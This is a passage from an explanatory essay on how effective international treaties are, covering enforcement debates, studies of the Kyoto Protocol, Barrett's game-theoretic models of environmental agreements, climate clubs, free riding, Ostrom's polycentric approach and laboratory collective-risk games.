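The pooled figures cannot show how much any group of treaties achieved. One study may measure tonnes of sulphur and another trade flows, so the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Suppose one study finds that a trade agreement raised trade by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5, and another finds that a pollution treaty cut emissions by 10%, with a standard error of 8. The Z-statistics are 4 and 1.25, although the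 second effect is five times as large. Trade economists can often use yearly data on thousands of pairs of countries, while a study of a pollution treaty may cover thirty countries. Better data may therefore account for some of the advantage of trade treaties.

The team also found that treaties outside trade and finance did better if they had enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. The team had announced in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare treaties by field and by enforcement, so it did not go looking for a pattern after seeing the results. But only 2 of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement provisions, and both were environmental. Anything else that set those two apart could explain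 the difference. Two cases are therefore weak support for Hoffman's advice that future treaties of this kind are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

Trade treaties worked whether or not they provided for enforcement, as Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. But a country whose partner breaks a tariff agreement can raise its own tariffs against that partner even if the treaty never mentions sanctions, so the finding does not show that enforcement is unnecessary in trade. By contrast, a country that resumes burning coal because its neighbour has done so harms everyone, including itself.

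Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also had larger effects. Poirier suggests that small groups may be more like-minded to begin with. Poirier and Hoffman add that negotiators in large forums may weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date the treaty became law. Hoffman's team thinks that negotiating and signing a treaty changes governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does. Governments may instead sign treaties when they have already decided to change course, which would produce the same pattern even if the treaties had no effect.

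### Who joins, and for which problems

States choose whether to join a treaty, so it is hard to measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. Suppose five countries already plan to cut their emissions by 20% and sign a treaty that commits them to do so, while five others plan no cuts and don't sign. A comparison would show that members cut emissions by 20% and non-members didn't cut them at all, even though the members would have made the same cuts without the treaty.

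Selection can also make a useful treaty look harmful, because governments tend to write treaties about problems that are getting worse. Suppose the countries around a polluted sea expect pollution to grow by 30%, and a treaty holds the growth to 10%. If pollution elsewhere stays level without a treaty, the treaty will appear to have raised pollution by 10%, even though it prevented two-thirds of the expected growth.

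Human rights treaties may suffer from another kind of selection. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that some governments ratify with no intention of keeping their commitments, to avoid criticism or to gain admission to an international organisation. This could explain an odd result in Hoffman and colleagues' study, where the same convention was associated with more child labour. The convention itself may have caused harm, but the association is weak evidence that it did. Nearly every country has joined, so there are few non-members to compare with.

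Researchers can adjust for factors that influence which countries join a treaty, such as income and past emissions. *The Participation Dilemma*, by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, surveys economists' findings on these factors for environmental agreements. But researchers can't adjust directly for a government's private intention to cut emissions, because no dataset records it.

A study's conclusion about a treaty can depend on how it handles selection. Several studies, including Ringquist and Kostadinova's, found that the 1985 Helsinki agreement on sulphur had no effect. Isaksen (2018) re-examined it together with the later European agreements on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds (such as solvents and fuel vapours), and found that all three led to sizeable reductions in emissions. It is therefore less certain that the Helsinki agreement failed than the earlier studies suggest.

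### Compliance and enforcement

In the early 1990s, a group of legal scholars and political scientists found the record of treaty compliance encouraging. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best known of them, argued that states mostly keep their agreements and that the threat of punishment does little to explain why. When states fall short, they argued, the usual reasons are that the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed. They therefore recommended settling disputes over meaning, providing money and expertise, and making each state's conduct visible to the others. Downs and colleagues called this the managerial school.

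The school's members also objected to punishment on practical grounds. Only powerful states can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against weak states, so other countries doubt the legitimacy of sanctions. Retaliation over a minor breach can set off a series of reprisals that does more damage than the breach.

Downs and colleagues replied that states comply without enforcement because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. In their supporting model, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of suspending the agreement for two periods after a breach is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of ending cooperation for good cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures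 depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a threat strong enough to protect a shallow agreement may be far too weak to protect a deep one.

Trade policy fits this prediction. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the early 1990s and created the World Trade Organization, they also made retaliation easier to authorise. Under the previous rules, a country could veto a ruling against itself, whereas the new rules let retaliation go ahead unless every member opposed it.

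Oil tankers are a more contested example. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and for more than two decades crews exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 governments instead began requiring separate ballast tanks, so that crews no longer filled oily cargo tanks with seawater and pumped it out again. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. The managerial school credits transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks but can hardly monitor what it discharges on the open sea. Downs and colleagues answer that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because a port can only punish a breach that it can detect.

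The ozone treaty is the managerial school's best evidence against Downs and colleagues. They counted the treaty as shallow, but they wrote in 1996, before developing countries had to make any cuts. The parties later agreed on much deeper reductions and relied mainly on help and pressure to secure compliance, though the treaty's trade measures and the limits on Russia's exports support Downs and colleagues' view.

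Chayes and Chayes also distinguished between complying with a treaty and solving the problem it addresses, so high compliance alone neither confirms nor refutes all of their argument. Downs and colleagues conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They emphasised enforcement partly because governments know how to use it, whereas nobody knows how to change another country's preferences on demand. The remaining disagreement is about deep agreements, and there are too few of them to settle it.

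### Kyoto under three methods

Kyoto is a useful test because it bound some industrialised countries and not others, and researchers have good data on emissions. The usual approach is to compare what happened in countries with binding targets with an estimate of what would have happened without them. Even so, competent researchers have reached opposite conclusions:

| Study | How it estimates emissions without Kyoto | Effect on emissions inside the countries with targets |
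|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* | An instrument for taking on a target | About 7% lower |
| Maamoun (2019), *The Kyoto Protocol* | Synthetic controls, averaged over the group | About 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler (2017), *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* | A separate synthetic control for each country | Very little evidence of a reduction |

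Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument, meaning something that makes a country more likely to accept a Kyoto target but does not otherwise affect its emissions. Governments that favour multilateral treaties tend to join both the court and Kyoto, and the court, which tries war crimes, has no direct effect on emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr then used only the differences in Kyoto commitments that court membership could predict, which should leave out the influence of countries' private plans to cut emissions.

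The method fails if court membership is linked to emissions other than through Kyoto. Many European countries joined the court, so other European policies that lowered emissions could look like an effect of Kyoto. The data also end in 2007, the year before the targets began to apply, so the estimate covers only what governments did to prepare.

Maamoun used synthetic controls, as did Almer and Winkler, the same method that West and colleagues applied to forest projects. Both Kyoto studies matched each country that had a target with a mix of countries that had none. Good matches are scarce because almost every rich country except the United States accepted a target, so the mix has to include developing countries, whose economies were growing quite differently. The starting date also affects the result. If the comparison starts in 2005, when the protocol took effect, any cuts that governments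 made in anticipation count as part of the "before" period and make the protocol look less effective.

The two studies differ mainly in whether they average across countries. Suppose Kyoto cut emissions by 7%, and the prediction for a single country is typically wrong by 8%. The effect would then be hard to distinguish from prediction error in any one country. If the errors are independent, averaging over 25 countries reduces the typical error to 8/√25, or 1.6%, and a 7% effect would be easy to detect. Almer and Winkler's weak results for individual countries could therefore be consistent with Maamoun's average.

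But the errors are not fully independent, because the recession that began in 2008 hit most of the countries with targets at once, just as their commitment period started. Averaging across countries does not remove a shock they share. Maamoun used a version of the method that estimates how strongly each country responded to common shocks before the treaty and adjusts for it. This helps if countries responded to the recession in the same way as they did to earlier shocks, which is uncertain for a crisis of that size.

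Even if the 7% is right, global emissions may have fallen by less, because some of the polluting production could have moved abroad. Economists call this carbon leakage. Suppose a country emits 100 units, 10 of them from making goods for export, and imports goods whose production emitted 20. Its carbon footprint, the emissions caused by what it consumes, is 110. It then closes a steelworks that emitted 7 units and buys the same steel from a foreign plant that emits just as much. Its own emissions fall to 93, but its footprint is still 110 and global emissions haven't changed.

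Aichele and Felbermayr found that the carbon footprints of countries with Kyoto targets did not fall, and that these countries' imported emissions rose relative to domestic ones. In a later study, they estimated that a binding target raised the carbon contained in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%. They interpreted this to mean that Kyoto had, at best, no effect on global emissions.

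More direct evidence on leakage is less discouraging. The EU's carbon market, which began in 2005, was one of its main tools for meeting its Kyoto target. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the market had shifted production abroad. This finding is plausible because carbon prices were low and governments gave manufacturers many of their permits for free. Some of the imports that Aichele and Felbermayr measured may reflect China's export boom after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 rather than leakage, though countries without targets also bought more Chinese goods.

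A study of Kyoto alone may attribute the effects of other treaties to it, because many of the European countries with Kyoto targets had also joined treaties on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Slechten and Verardi point out that the same source often emits these pollutants along with CO2. They suggest that the treaties on them may together have reduced CO2, even if Kyoto achieved very little.

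On the available evidence, it is somewhat more likely than not that Kyoto cut emissions in the countries that accepted targets. The evidence that it cut global emissions is weaker, and any global cut was small. Countries with targets produced about a quarter of the world's CO2, so a 7% cut in their emissions would have lowered the global total by less than 2%, even with no leakage. Global emissions grew by more than that in a typical year of the 2000s.

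### Databases built on expert judgement

Some political scientists have instead asked specialists to judge each regime. *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (Miles, Underdal and colleagues, 2002) used detailed case studies to score regimes and their components on how much they had improved matters compared with having no regime, and how close they had come to the best available solution. *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Young and Zürn, 2006) covered 23 regimes, with two experts usually coding each one separately. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared the two databases and concluded that regimes make a difference.

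This picture is more favourable than the one Hoffman and colleagues give, partly because experts can credit a regime with effects on countries outside it. Suppose a treaty leads companies to develop a cheap substitute for a pollutant. Members cut their use from 100 to 60, and non-members, who can buy the same substitute, cut theirs from 100 to 65. A statistical comparison of the two groups would give an effect of 5. An expert who believes that everyone would have stayed at 100 without the treaty will put the effect at 40 for members and 35 for non-members. Leakage biases the comparison in the other direction. It raises emissions outside the treaty, so the gap between members and non-members overstates the treaty's effect.

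Statistical methods also work poorly for treaties that every country has joined, because there are no outsiders for comparison. The ozone treaty, the most successful environmental treaty, is therefore one of the hardest to evaluate this way. An expert can instead study the history to determine, for example, whether a factory closed because of a treaty deadline or because its products had stopped selling.

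But the experts have to imagine what would have happened without the regime, and they may be inclined to credit it, since many have spent years studying or advising it. Two experts can also agree because they have read the same literature. Most regimes in the databases are prominent and lasted long enough to attract specialists, so they probably do better than the average treaty. The databases are therefore better evidence of how regimes can work than of how often they work.

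A larger database does not necessarily solve these problems. In *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, Adipudi and Kim (2024) modelled 378 environmental agreements, but they assumed that features such as a scientific body, a secretariat or an enforcement mechanism make an agreement more capable. In their model, having more and richer members also makes an agreement more capable, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects in smaller forums. Researchers can use the model to explore how agreements might interact, but not to determine whether any of them worked.

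The expert databases are more useful for judging a new problem because Miles and colleagues also scored how difficult each problem was. They called a problem malign when the parties' interests conflicted, as they do when each state gains by leaving the effort to others, and benign when the parties mainly needed to coordinate. Regimes did worse on malign problems, especially when knowledge was poor, though some with strong institutions or leadership succeeded. A success rate averaged over all treaties mixes the two kinds of problem, so it will tend to understate the chances of an agreement on shared standards and overstate the chances of one that requires states to forgo something valuable.

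## What game theory predicts about agreements without a world government

Miles and colleagues found that regimes do worse on malign problems, as game theorists would expect. Economists have asked what states could still agree on if each was free to stay out or leave. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett concluded that a treaty can do little when many countries share the problem.

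### Who joins and who stays out

In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to sign. The members then choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Let M(k) be what each member gets when there are k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. The agreement is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member gains by leaving: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)
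- No outsider gains by joining: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

Suppose there are 20 countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 3.5, and each cut gives every country 1, including the one that makes it. No country will cut alone, because it would spend 3.5 to gain 1. But a group of k countries gains a total of k from each member's cut, so cutting benefits the group if it has at least four members.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joins gets |
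|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 19 | – | – |

Only an agreement of four meets both conditions. If one of the four left, the other three would together gain only 3 from each cut, less than it costs, so they would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its net gain of 0.5. An outsider gets 4 without cutting, and would get only 1.5 if it joined and made its own cut. In an agreement of ten, any member does better by leaving, because the other nine would go on cutting.

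The four members get 0.5 each and the 16 outsiders get 4 each, a total of 66. If all 20 countries cut, the total would be 330. On Helm and Sprinz's scale from 0 to 1, this treaty scores 0.2.

A background text from the FAO describes a version in which countries choose how much to cut, and each extra unit costs more than the last. With ten countries, the stable agreement has three members. It raises the total gain from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 if all ten cooperated, so it achieves about 12% of the improvement that full cooperation would bring.

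The model does allow large agreements, but mostly when there is little to gain from them. If a cut cost 15.5 in the 20-country example, a group would need 16 members before cutting was worthwhile, and an agreement of 16 would be stable. Its total gain would be 72 out of a possible 90. This treaty would look far more successful than the agreement of four, because it would have four times the members and a score of 0.8, but the world would gain only 6 more from it than from the smaller agreement.

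This is a second reason to distrust wide membership as a measure of success, besides Downs and colleagues' point about shallow treaties. The Paris Agreement fits both arguments, since nearly every country has joined and each chooses its own targets.

The model assumes identical countries, but real countries differ. If one large country received 4 from each cut, it would make its own cut, which costs 3.5, without any treaty, much as the United States stood to gain by cutting CFCs alone. Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, treat such differences as a special difficulty for international public goods, because small countries can leave most of the effort to large ones. But when a few countries account for most of the benefits and most of the emissions, an agreement among them can achieve much more than its small membership suggests.

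### Repeated play and side payments

Governments meet year after year, so they can punish a country later for what it does now. Suppose all 20 countries agree to cut every year and to stop cutting for good if any of them cheats. A cheat would gain 2.5 once and then lose 16.5 every year, so a patient government would not cheat. But the other 19 would also lose by carrying out the threat, so once someone had cheated, they would be tempted to forgive it and start again. A government that expected forgiveness would have little to fear from cheating.

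Barrett's 1994 article therefore includes a second model, in which only "renegotiation-proof" threats count, meaning threats that countries would not want to bargain away after someone cheats. In an agreement of four, the other three could stop cutting until the cheat had cut alone for a year. Each of the three would get 1 that year without cutting, compared with 0.5 if they forgave the cheat, so the threat is credible. If 19 countries punished one cheat in the same way, each would get 1 instead of 16.5, so they would rather forgive. The repeated game gives the same stable size, four, as the game played once.

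That result depends on everyone joining in the punishment. Froyn and Hovi (2008), in *A climate agreement with full participation*, showed that a large agreement can hold even if only some members punish cheating. In the example, three of the 19 could stop cutting for a year while the cheat and the other 16 continued. Each of the three would get 17 instead of 16.5, so they would be willing to punish. The cheat would lose more that year than it had gained. Repetition can therefore support much more cooperation than Barrett's models suggest. The members would need to detect cheating quickly and agree in advance on who will punish, and the other 16 would have to accept a year of lower gains. The Paris Agreement has no such arrangement.

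Members could also pay outsiders to cut. In the example, a fifth country would lose 2.5 by cutting, but its cut would bring the four members 4 in total. If each member paid 0.7, the fifth country would receive 2.8 and all five would be better off. But a member that left would no longer have to pay and could ask for payment itself. Side payments therefore work best when donors have committed themselves, or when one donor gains enough to pay alone. The ozone treaty's fund shows that governments can sometimes commit on a large scale, although it cost little compared with climate policy.

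### Trade penalties and climate clubs

A country that stays out of an agreement can still enjoy a stable climate, but members can deny it something else, such as easy access to their markets. Suppose each member's trade restrictions lower each outsider's payoff by 0.2. If joining leaves a country 2.5 worse off overall, apart from this penalty, it will join once the total penalty exceeds 2.5. With 12 members the penalty is 2.4, so the country stays out, but with 13 it is 2.6, so the country joins, as does every remaining country after it.

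All 20 countries can now be members without any of them wanting to leave. But the agreement of four is still stable, because four members can impose a penalty of only 0.8. The countries therefore face a coordination game, in which each wants to join if enough others do. The difficulty is getting from four members to 13. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's trade measures changed the ozone problem in the same way.

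In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus applied the idea to climate change. Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without tariffs, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts. At the lower carbon prices, tariffs of a few percent were enough to bring in every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff was not. The club could therefore secure moderate cuts more easily than the deep cuts needed to meet governments' temperature goals.

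Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods partly because a charge on the carbon in each product would be complicated and affect too little trade to change a government's mind. A small tariff can also slightly benefit the countries that impose it by lowering the prices they pay for imports, which makes the threat credible. But his simulations leave out retaliation, and the tariffs would probably break existing trade law unless governments changed it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, had already warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to split the problem into separate, linked agreements. The later treaty amendment on HFCs resembles this approach.

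Nordhaus also overstates how badly Kyoto fared without penalties. According to IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), he claimed that countries dropped out one by one once cutting emissions became costly. The United States stayed out and Canada left, which supports him on participation, but Kyoto's compliance record does not support him.

The EU's carbon border charge (the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism) is a partial real-world test. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers only had to report emissions until the end of 2025, but they must pay for emissions from goods imported from 1 January 2026 onwards. Under rules amended in October 2025, they start buying certificates in February 2027 and settle the first year's bill by the end of September 2027. They pay for only part of the emissions at first, because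 EU factories still receive many of their carbon permits free. The EU plans to end those free permits and charge importers in full by 2034.

The EU reduces its carbon charge on imports by any carbon price already paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of CO2 and the EU's carbon price is €75 per tonne of CO2, the full charge is €150. If the exporting country taxes those emissions at the same rate, the EU charge falls to zero and the exporting country's treasury collects the €150 instead. This gives governments of countries that export a lot of steel to the EU a reason to price carbon.

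Some exporters have moved in that direction. Turkey passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. But both governments had been working on carbon markets for years, so the border charge may have sped up these decisions without being their main cause. India has objected to the charge, and Russia began a complaint against it at the World Trade Organization in 2025. The EU also promised the United States "additional flexibilities" in a trade deal that year, which supports Barrett's worry about credibility.

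The charge is a much weaker penalty than the one Nordhaus proposed. It applies to a few products, and most of the world's output of those products never goes to Europe. It also depends on each product's emissions, so a country with no climate policy can send its cleanest steel to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere. If foreign climate policy changed little, that would therefore be weak evidence that a full club would fail.

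The charge also protects European producers, which some economists consider an advantage. In Deojain and Lindequist's (2024) model, protectionist climate policies help countries coordinate on cutting emissions, provided the policies do not distort trade too much.

### Known catastrophes and cheaper technology

Fear of a catastrophe might substitute for a penalty. In Barrett (2013), *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, damage jumps if total emissions cuts fall below some threshold, and the outcome depends most on whether countries know where the threshold is.

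Suppose each of 20 countries will lose 3 units in a catastrophe unless they all cut their emissions. If the other 19 cut, the last country would save 2.5 units by not cutting but lose 3 in the catastrophe, so it cuts even without a threat of punishment. The outcome in which no country cuts is also stable, since no country can prevent the catastrophe alone, but a treaty can solve that problem by assuring each country that the others will cut.

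Now suppose the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. If 19 other countries cut, the last country's cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in 20. The damage to each country would have to exceed 50, rather than 2.5, for that last cut to be worthwhile. Every country might therefore agree that the danger was terrible and still find that its own cut made too little difference.

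Uncertainty about the damage itself matters much less. If the catastrophe is equally likely to do 0 or 6 units of damage to each country, the average is still 3, and a government that goes by averages will still cut emissions. Barrett gives the Millennium Bug as an example. People knew when computers might fail but not how bad the failures would be.

Barrett's own example also has 20 countries, which together need to cut 600 units to avoid catastrophe. If they know this threshold exactly, they can coordinate as long as a catastrophe would cost each of them at least 421. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 590 to 610, Barrett calculates that the damage would have to be 8,703 for countries to cut enough to rule out catastrophe. That figure looks too high. Each country would be cutting 30.5 units, and cutting one unit less would save it about 29.5 but add a one-in-20 chance of catastrophe.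 On the model's own assumptions, damage of around 590 should be enough to deter it. With a range of 450 to 750, the same calculation gives about 11,000. A little uncertainty may therefore be less harmful than Barrett thought, but a lot of it still destroys the incentive to coordinate. Laboratory tests in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* broadly fit his prediction.

For climate change, the uncertainty is large. Barrett cites an estimate that puts a critical threshold for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts of CO2 per million parts of air. Governments have agreed on temperature limits such as 2°C, but damage does not jump at exactly that point, so countries do not expect disaster from slightly more warming. Barrett suggests that the problem would be solved if disaster were certain to strike at a known concentration.

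Cheaper technology can also turn the dilemma into a coordination game, without threats or disasters. Suppose the cost of cutting emissions starts at 3.5 and falls by 0.2 for every other country that cuts, because factories get better at making clean equipment as they make more of it. Once 13 others have cut, a country would pay 0.9 for a benefit to itself of 1, so it cuts out of self-interest. The tipping point is the same as with the trade penalties, but nobody has to punish outsiders, and the countries that cut early have no reason to stop.

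Hale (2018) argues in *Catalytic cooperation* that climate policy often works like this and that the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource, is the wrong model for it. Governments differ in how much they want to act, some emissions cuts bring benefits at home, and early action can make later action easier. A treaty would then be most useful for getting willing countries started, and pledges that governments revise every few years would do that better than penalties. This account fits solar power well, but less well where clean methods are still expensive and few governments have been willing to go first.

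We cannot tell from theory alone which of these games governments are playing. In *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy*, DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) examined the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes without ties. They judged that 25 could describe climate negotiations. These 25 include prisoner's dilemmas, coordination games, and games in which the players have no conflict.

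### Whether free riding explains climate policy

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that economists have focused on the wrong problem, free riding. If free riding drove climate policy, they say, governments would act when others acted, hold back when others didn't, and do little until a treaty limited free riding. They reviewed the record and found that governments adopted climate policies without waiting for an effective treaty, and seemed to pay little attention to whether others were doing their share.

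Their alternative explanation is domestic conflict. Coal companies, oil producers and their workers stand to lose from climate policy, while makers of clean equipment and people exposed to climate damage stand to gain. A government acts when the winners have more political power than the losers, and reverses its policy when that changes. E-International Relations discusses similar work by Colgan and colleagues, who also reject the idea that climate change is a collective action problem.

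Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of free riding predict neither of the patterns that Aklin and Mildenberger looked for. The ten-country example supports their argument. Each country there cuts 40 units without a treaty, because the first units are cheap enough to be worth cutting for its own benefit alone. A country outside a treaty also cuts exactly 40, however much the members cut. So governments that act alone and ignore one another may still be free riding, in the sense that they cut far less than would be best for everyone. Aklin and Mildenberger held to their view in a response, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

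Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic. But if free riding is compatible with both action and inaction, whether or not governments copy each other, then the record of climate policy is weak evidence for free riding as well as against it. People who cite failed climate talks as proof that states free ride make the same mistake as critics who cite unilateral action as proof that they don't.

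More specific evidence mostly counts against a simple version of the theory. Melnick notes that in the traditional view, one country's efforts should discourage another's, but argues that governments can learn from each other that climate policy is worthwhile. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* finds that for every tonne the United States pledged to cut under the Paris Agreement, other countries pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes. Other countries therefore did not leave all the pledging to the United States, but this does not show that American pledges caused theirs, and governments bear no cost from a pledge until they carry it out.

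Public opinion is also hard to reconcile with the idea that states bargain carefully with each other. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Foreign governments' promises raised support for ambitious policy only when they were unconditional, even though a solution to the prisoner's dilemma would seem to need conditional promises ("we will if you will"). But governments negotiate treaties, and they may respond to conditional offers even if voters do not.

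The two explanations can be combined. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* traces the failure to cooperate partly to fossil-fuel producers, who bear concentrated costs and lobby against climate policy. Free riding helps them because, if most of the benefit of a country's cuts goes to foreigners, the policy's domestic winners gain less and have less reason to fight for it. A treaty or a penalty can also change the balance between the policy's domestic supporters and opponents. For example, a steelmaker facing the EU's border charge may prefer to pay a carbon tax at home and so stop opposing one.

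The domestic explanation better fits Saudi Arabia's position in Antalya and the swings in Brazil's deforestation. Free riding better explains why countries that promise money to others often give less than is needed, and why emissions cuts stay well below what would be best for the world even where governments favour them.

### Many overlapping efforts

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, thought governments and scholars relied too heavily on a single global treaty. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she proposed "polycentric" governance, in which cities, states, companies and groups of countries each act where they have influence and monitor one another.

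Part of her case came from field research. Villagers and fishers in many countries had managed forests, irrigation systems and fishing grounds for generations without private ownership or central government control, although simple models predicted that they would ruin these resources. They often succeeded when they could talk to each other, monitor use themselves and punish rule-breakers mildly at first.

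She also pointed out that many cuts bring local benefits. Suppose a country in the 20-country example burns less coal, and the cleaner air saves it 3 in medical costs. After those savings, the cut costs the country only 0.5 and brings it 1 in climate benefits, so it has reason to act without a treaty. A city can make the same calculation for buses or insulation. If dozens of places try different policies, others can copy whatever works, and one hostile national government or veto at a COP cannot stop them all.

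Ostrom acknowledged the drawbacks, including leakage, inconsistent rules and continued free riding. The fishers she studied also had advantages that governments lack in climate policy. They could see who was overfishing, met each other often and depended on the same stock for a living. Nearly two hundred governments share the atmosphere, and much of the damage will fall on people not yet born. Local benefits also motivate only some of the necessary cuts. A city may insulate its buildings to save money, but it has little reason of its own to pay for capturing CO2 from a cement works, because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

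## What laboratory games show about shared, delayed risks

The fishers Ostrom studied had several advantages at once, so we can't tell from their success how much each one helped. In a laboratory game, researchers can let some groups talk, keep others silent and hold everything else the same. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies that use such games to examine climate cooperation. The most common type, with 67 studies, tests whether a group will pay enough to avoid a loss that would hit every member.

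### The collective-risk game

The evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced this type of game in 2008. Six anonymous players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then see what the others gave. If the fund holds at least €120 after the last round, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it holds less, they may lose all of it, and they know from the start how likely that is.

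An equal share of the target is €20 per player, or €2 a round. Milinski's team tested three levels of risk, with ten groups at each.

| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached the target | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects to keep if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a 10% risk, players did better on average by not paying, and at 50% it made no difference, so the results don't show that people ignore a danger until it is almost certain. A group clearly gained by reaching the target only at a 90% risk, and even then half the groups narrowly failed. A player could give a little less than €20 and hope that someone else would make up the difference, but if several players did this, the group would fall short.

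### Pledges and inequality

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used the same game with a 50% risk, but a computer made the players' choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it contributed €2 a round for each player. In the others, it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, which left the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. In some groups, players could also announce twice during the game how much they intended to give, but they didn't have to keep these pledges.

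| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges, compared with 7 of 20 without them. They say that communication increased success "dramatically", but with so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Other experiments make a real effect more likely. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt about the game and its prospects, although committed free riders ignored the messages.

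At the same 50% risk, five of the equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with one of Milinski's groups. This could be chance, or the three opening rounds of automatic fair shares may have helped. If they did, the result of a game depends a lot on what happens before the players make their own choices.

In the successful unequal groups, rich players made up for their earlier free ride, and by the end rich and poor players had each given about €20. In the failing groups, the rich gave about €13 and the poor €18, and the poor would not cover the rest. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that rich players should have given more in the rounds they controlled.

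Poor players sometimes accept an unfair split. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones contributed more than the richer ones. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that the poor contributed a disproportionately large share.

Most of these games last about an hour, which leaves little time for habits to form. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues ran one for 30 days (*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, 2021). Players who faced a higher risk developed stronger shared expectations about how much to give, and these expectations held up better when the risk later changed.

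### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett's theory of thresholds predicts that countries will avoid a catastrophe if they know the threshold that triggers it and fail if they don't. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

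When players knew that their group had to buy 150 chips to avoid a loss, eight groups out of ten bought enough. In each of the other two, a single player broke a pledge. Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten bought enough. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group suffered the loss. On average, players in these groups proposed that their group buy 166 chips, pledged 158 between them and bought 77.

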